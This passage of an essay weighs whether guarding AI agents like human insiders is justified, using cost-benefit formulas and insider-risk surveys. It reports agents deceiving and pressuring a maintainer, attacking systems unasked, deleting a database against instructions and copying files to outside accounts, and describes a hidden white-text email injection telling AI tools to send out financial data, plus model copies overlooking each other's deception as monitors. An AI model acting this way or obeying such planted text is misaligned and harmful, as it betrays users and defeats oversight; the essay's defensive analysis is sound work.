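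A cashier could still complain, correctly, that the bank gives her some chance of being a thief. If one cashier in 1,000 steals and the bank knows nothing else about her, it should put the chance at 1 in 1,000. That estimate is a presumption of a sort, but it is much weaker than a belief that she steals. A car insurer similarly allows for a crash when it sets a careful driver's premium.

Organizations with a lot to lose go further and plan for an insider who is already there. Kelly says they have to assume their vetting may have failed, and says of large organizations, "let's assume that an insider is in there." After Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave classified files to WikiLeaks, the US government set out to give every agency with classified information a team to look for such insiders. The agencies were still setting up these teams when Edward Snowden made his disclosures.

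These teams assume hostility for planning purposes, just as an engineer designs a bridge to survive the worst flood in a century without expecting that flood next spring. Kelly himself thinks most minor security violations come from people who are just trying to get their work done.

Assuming that a large workforce includes a spy casts little suspicion on any one employee. If a company of 10,000 people assumes that it employs one spy, each employee is still 99.99% likely to be innocent. Copies of an AI model share their parameters, so if one is hostile, the others may be too. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, a Google DeepMind report from July 2026, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues put insider threats at under 0.1% of human employees but warn that nearly all of a company's internal AI agents could be threats. Shlegeris compares this to discovering that a large part of an organization is deeply compromised.

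A developer therefore can't say, as the company can, that each worker is almost certainly innocent under its assumption. It has to argue instead that it can plan for a possibility without believing it. That is true, but planning costs money, so the developer still has to explain why this possibility is worth the expense.

### How much insider harm is deliberate

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a survey covering 354 organizations and 7,490 incidents, gives a rough idea of how often insiders cause harm on purpose. Careless or negligent employees caused 53% of the incidents, malicious insiders caused 27%, and outsiders with stolen credentials caused 20%.

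The 20% figure is only a loose measure of manipulation. Thieves commonly get credentials by tricking employees with phishing emails, and DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) counts credential theft under "outsmarted employees". But a thief can also get an employee's password from a hacked website without fooling the employee.

DTEX, which sponsored the survey behind the *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), sells software for managing insider risk. It promotes the report as proof that insider-risk programs pay for themselves, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The survey also covers only organizations that had at least one serious insider incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

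Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022), an earlier survey in the series, lists further weaknesses. The sampling wasn't scientific, so nobody can calculate margins of error for the results. The researchers also asked staff to estimate costs over four weeks and scaled the answers up to a year, without seeing the companies' accounts.

The new figures don't quite fit together either. Ponemon Institute gives averages of 13.8 negligent incidents, 6.3 malicious ones and 5.3 credential thefts. If these are averages per organization, 354 organizations would have had about 9,000 incidents, rather than 7,490. Other surveys differ even on how common insider incidents are. PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026) found that 33% of respondents had experienced one in the past 12 months, while TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a survey that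 put the share at 90%.

The 27% figure also depends on someone's judgment of which incidents were malicious. The true share could be well above that, because a thief who makes his copying look like a mistake is misclassified, and one who is never caught isn't in the data.

Still, mistakes also outnumber abuses in a much larger collection. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches contributed by almost a hundred organizations. Miscellaneous errors made up 8% of the breaches and misuse of privileges 3%, so errors were about 73% of the two categories combined. In the Ponemon survey, negligence makes up 66% of negligent and malicious incidents combined.

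On average, a malicious incident costs about as much as a negligent one. The Ponemon Institute puts the malicious one at about $742,000 and the negligent one at about $747,000. But averages are a poor guide to the rare case that ruins a company, as Nick Leeson ruined Barings. Verizon notes that an employee who acts maliciously can occasionally do more damage than an outside attacker.

These figures fit allowing for hostility much better than believing in it. At the average organization in the Ponemon survey, malicious insiders account for $4.7 million of the $19.5 million yearly cost. A measure that works only against malice can therefore affect less than a quarter of that cost.

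### When a measure is worth its cost

A measure pays if the expected losses it prevents, from error and from malice together, exceed its cost. Let *E* be the average yearly loss from harm that the worker doesn't intend, and *a* the share of it that the measure prevents. Let *q* be the chance in a given year that the worker deliberately causes a loss of *M*, and *b* the share of that loss that the measure prevents. If the measure costs *C* a year, it pays when

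aE + bqM > C.

Losses from manipulation belong in *E*. The outsider who deceives a cashier is malicious, but the cashier isn't.

Suppose that wrong prices on a company's website cost it $200,000 in an average year. For $60,000 a year, it can have a colleague check each change, which would halve the loss. The check prevents

0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000,

so the company is $40,000 better off. This is true even if *q* is zero, meaning that nobody would ever change a price dishonestly. If an AI agent sets the prices and makes equally expensive mistakes, the check pays for exactly the same reason.

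The risk of error justifies only a limited amount of checking, though. After the first check, $100,000 of expected losses remain. A second check that halves them again prevents $50,000 of losses but costs another $60,000, so it is worthwhile only if it also prevents at least $10,000 of deliberate harm. A more accurate worker also leaves fewer losses for the next check to prevent. If the agent's mistakes would cost less than $120,000 a year, halving them would save less than $60,000, so error alone would not justify even one check. As models become more reliable, developers will have to justify more of their security measures by the chance of deliberate harm.

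Now suppose that a company considers paying $2 million a year for a team that looks for agents hiding what they have done. The team helps only against deliberate deception. It would prevent 40% of a possible $500 million loss, or $200 million, so it pays if

*q* × $200 million > $2 million,

which means that *q* has to be more than 1%. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the company spends $2 million to save $1 million. At 2%, it saves $4 million.

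A company can hire the team without believing its model is hostile. It could think there is a 98% chance that nothing will happen this year. But it does have to think the chance of deliberate deception on this scale is above 1%, which it didn't have to think to run the price check.

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $500 million the same as a certain loss of $5 million, so it ignores whether the company could survive the larger loss. A company that couldn't may reasonably pay more than the rule allows, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back.

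### Testing the employee precedent

The employee precedent starts from the claim that organizations guard against loyal staff, which the objector has no reason to deny.

The next claim is that organizations can do this without presuming anyone hostile. This is plainly correct for measures like the price check. Limits on access, second reviews, monthly reconciliations and recoverable backups all reduce losses that nobody intended.

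An organization can justify a measure like the $2 million team without believing that anyone is hostile, but not knowing people's intentions isn't a sufficient reason by itself. The chance of deliberate harm also has to be high enough, given the size of the possible loss, to justify the measure. The same is mostly true of staged temptations and tests that a developer keeps out of training, because they would uncover little if the model were honest but made mistakes.

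The next premise is that a deployed model is like an employee in that it has legitimate access and nobody can be certain what it will do. The comparison holds up well for errors. Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast gives TechTarget the example of a business that let AI agents run its marketing with access to all its customer data. The agents emailed customers' data to the wrong clients and copied competitors in on messages. Juncker doesn't name the business, and his company sells protection against such errors, but the deletion at PocketOS is a well-documented case of the same kind. It is much harder to show that models and employees are similarly likely to cause harm deliberately.

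The last premise is that the measures still work when a model takes the employee's place. This affects *a* and *b* in the formula, the shares of the losses that a measure prevents. Suppose the company replaces its team's investigators with copies of the model they are investigating. If the copies tend to overlook one another's deception, *b* might fall from 40% to 4%. The team would then prevent only $20 million of the $500 million loss. If it still cost $2 million, the chance of that loss would have to be above 10%, instead of 1%, for the team to be worth its cost.

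The precedent therefore gives a developer good reason to adopt some measures for guarding its model, but not others. If preventing mistakes and manipulation is enough to justify a measure, the argument doesn't depend on how loyal the model is. For other measures, it requires an estimate of the model's loyalty, and the objection is strongest there.

### The objector's best reply

Some employees have been disloyal. Pistillo and colleagues list several, including Manning and Harold Martin, a defense contractor's IT specialist who kept secret documents in his house and car. ACFE's fraud cases include many more. A bank that allows for the possibility of a dishonest cashier is generalizing from real cases.

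The objector can say that a developer has no comparable record. The dispute is about whether training produces models that deliberately deceive people, and putting 1% into a formula doesn't settle it. On this view, the precedent shows how to reason once the chance of deliberate harm is known, but estimating that chance requires evidence about models.

This reply is better than the complaint that guarding is an accusation, because it accepts that an organization can guard against hostility without believing that anyone is hostile. Martin and Mercer, who favor the comparison with employees, give it some support. They suggest that what looks like calculated deceit in a language model may be an unintended result of ambiguous prompts or patterns in the training data. They argue that such models aren't liars, because the models neither know nor care whether what they say is true.

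They also say that misleading answers aren't a sign of scheming, because language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. Whether a model is conscious matters less for security. A chess program can set a trap and capture its opponent's queen without being conscious.

More evidence has appeared since Martin and Mercer wrote in April 2025. In AISI's tests, for example, an agent used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The objector can fairly answer that AISI had set its agents to attack computer networks, so the incident doesn't show that the model had hostile aims of its own.

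Deliberate harm doesn't require hostile aims. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of insider risk include people who believe their actions are righteous or harmless. A model that secretly reports its employer to the authorities may be trying to do good, and one that lies to a maintainer may be trying to finish its task. The expensive measures are meant for cases like these, because both models can hide what they are doing and look for a way around whatever stops them.

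The dispute is then narrower than the objector first suggested. Models can deceive people in pursuit of a task, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. The remaining uncertainty is how often a model would do such things in ordinary work, and whether it would do them on a scale that could cost $500 million. None of the incidents of 2026 is known to have cost close to that much.

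### When uncertainty is enough

A developer can answer that it doesn't have to settle the dispute first. Suppose a manager thinks it 60% likely that the model would never deceive anyone on a large scale. She gives the remaining 40% to the possibility that it would, with a 3% chance of a $500 million loss each year. Her overall estimate is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3% = 1.2%,

which is enough to justify the $2 million team. She sides with the objector about what is most likely, but she should still pay for the team.

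Someone who wants to refuse the team also has to claim that the model's chance of causing such a loss is below 1% a year. A lack of proof that the model deceives people doesn't establish this. If the chance were 1% a year, a company would have to go about 300 years without such a loss before the probability of its clean record fell below 5%. A hundred companies could collect 300 years of experience in three years, but only if they all used the same model for similar work, and developers often replace a model sooner than that.

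The missing record doesn't support a figure above 1% either. Both sides have to judge from weaker evidence, such as experiments, smaller incidents and what they know about training. But the developer can reasonably reject a rule that treats the chance as zero until someone proves otherwise.

The larger the possible loss, the less likely it has to be to justify the same measure. For a measure that costs $2 million a year and prevents 40% of the loss, the break-even points are as follows.

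| Possible loss | Yearly chance at which the measure breaks even |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 billion | 0.001% |

The last row shows how this reasoning can be taken too far. Nobody can tell whether the yearly chance of a $500 billion loss is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. At 1 in 100,000, the measure breaks even. At 1 in 10 million, it prevents an expected loss of only $20,000. But someone who wants the measure anyway can imagine a loss 100 times as large, and it breaks even again. In this way, a tiny probability could justify any cost, whatever the evidence.

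The same trick also works against the measure. There is presumably a tiny chance that a security team will pause the one agent that would have stopped a disaster. If the imagined disaster is large enough, that chance could outweigh everything else in the calculation, and following the rule would then mean doing without the team.

A deployer can avoid most of this by asking for evidence of how the harm would come about and by comparing measures with one another. Money spent on a danger with a 1 in 10 million chance isn't available for one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Many harms from agents are far more likely than 1 in 10 million. AISI's tests took place under unusual conditions, but agents misbehaved in them often enough that the case for guarding against similar behavior doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

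### Defenses sized for people

Organizations tend to build their defenses for the employees they have. Martin and Mercer expect that AI insiders could be faster, cheaper and more effective than human ones. An analyst who reads the alerts every morning can prevent most of the loss if a thief needs several weeks to copy a database, but almost none of it if a model copies the database in a minute.

A more capable insider can both increase the possible loss and reduce the share of it that a measure prevents. Suppose that the loss the $2 million team guards against rises from $500 million to $5 billion, while the share that the team prevents falls from 40% to 4%. The team still prevents $200 million of the loss, so it still pays if the yearly chance is above 1%. But if the chance is exactly 1%, the expected loss that remains each year rises from

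1% × 60% × $500 million = $3 million

to

1% × 96% × $5 billion = $48 million.

A measure can therefore be worth adopting and still leave the deployer in serious danger. The employee precedent is a reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't show that the usual level of safeguards is enough.

Some human insiders are already far more capable than a dishonest cashier. According to Martin and Mercer, insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. Intelligence agencies, unlike hotels, design their defenses with such people in mind. A hotel that lets a very capable model handle its bookings and payments may need defenses closer to an agency's, though Hanssen evaded even those for two decades.

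The number of AI agents makes the mismatch worse. Companies protect themselves from outsiders mainly with automatic barriers, because a website may have too many users for anyone to watch. They rely more on reviews and investigations for staff, who need broader access and are fewer in number. A large force of agents may need the access of staff and be almost as numerous as the public. Automatic barriers would block much of the agents' useful work, and there wouldn't be enough people to review the rest.

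If no affordable combination of measures reduces the remaining loss to a tolerable level, the deployer can choose not to use the model for that work. Employers make the same choice about people when they decide that nobody should have a certain kind of access.

### If a model is only a tool

Some people think AI systems shouldn't be compared with employees at all. hmartyb, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who argues from experience in IT, regards AI as the next step in automation after scripts and macros. On this view, a model is not an insider, because it has no intent and a human administrator controls it. hmartyb adds that a properly aligned AI is easier to control than a person, since it won't plug in a USB stick found in the parking lot.

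If this is right, there is no need to worry about accusing a model, because a safeguard on a tool, such as the blade guard on a circular saw, isn't an accusation. The price check is still just as worthwhile, because its value never depended on anyone's intentions. The tool view mainly counts against measures like the $2 million team, which would be looking for deception in something that can't deceive.

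The phrase "properly aligned" is the weak point. hmartyb claims that an organization can explicitly enforce the alignment of its internal AI, which it can't do with people. But PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite its written instructions. An organization can enforce a list of permitted actions, which limits what the model can do but doesn't make it aligned.

Models also differ from macros in a way that matters for security, because an agent works out its own steps instead of following ones that someone wrote down and can reread. Juncker told TechTarget about an email that contained instructions in white text on a white background for any AI tool that read it to search the user's inbox for financial information and send it to a certain address. An ordinary mail-sorting macro would not have acted on the hidden text, but an agent might take it as an instruction.

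An organization may need to treat an agent's access much as it treats an employee's, whatever it calls the agent. In another of Juncker's examples, an employee gave an agent their own credentials to gather research, and the agent copied the organization's entire online file store to an outside account. The employee later left, but nobody closed the login, and the agent kept working until security tools detected the unusual amount of activity.
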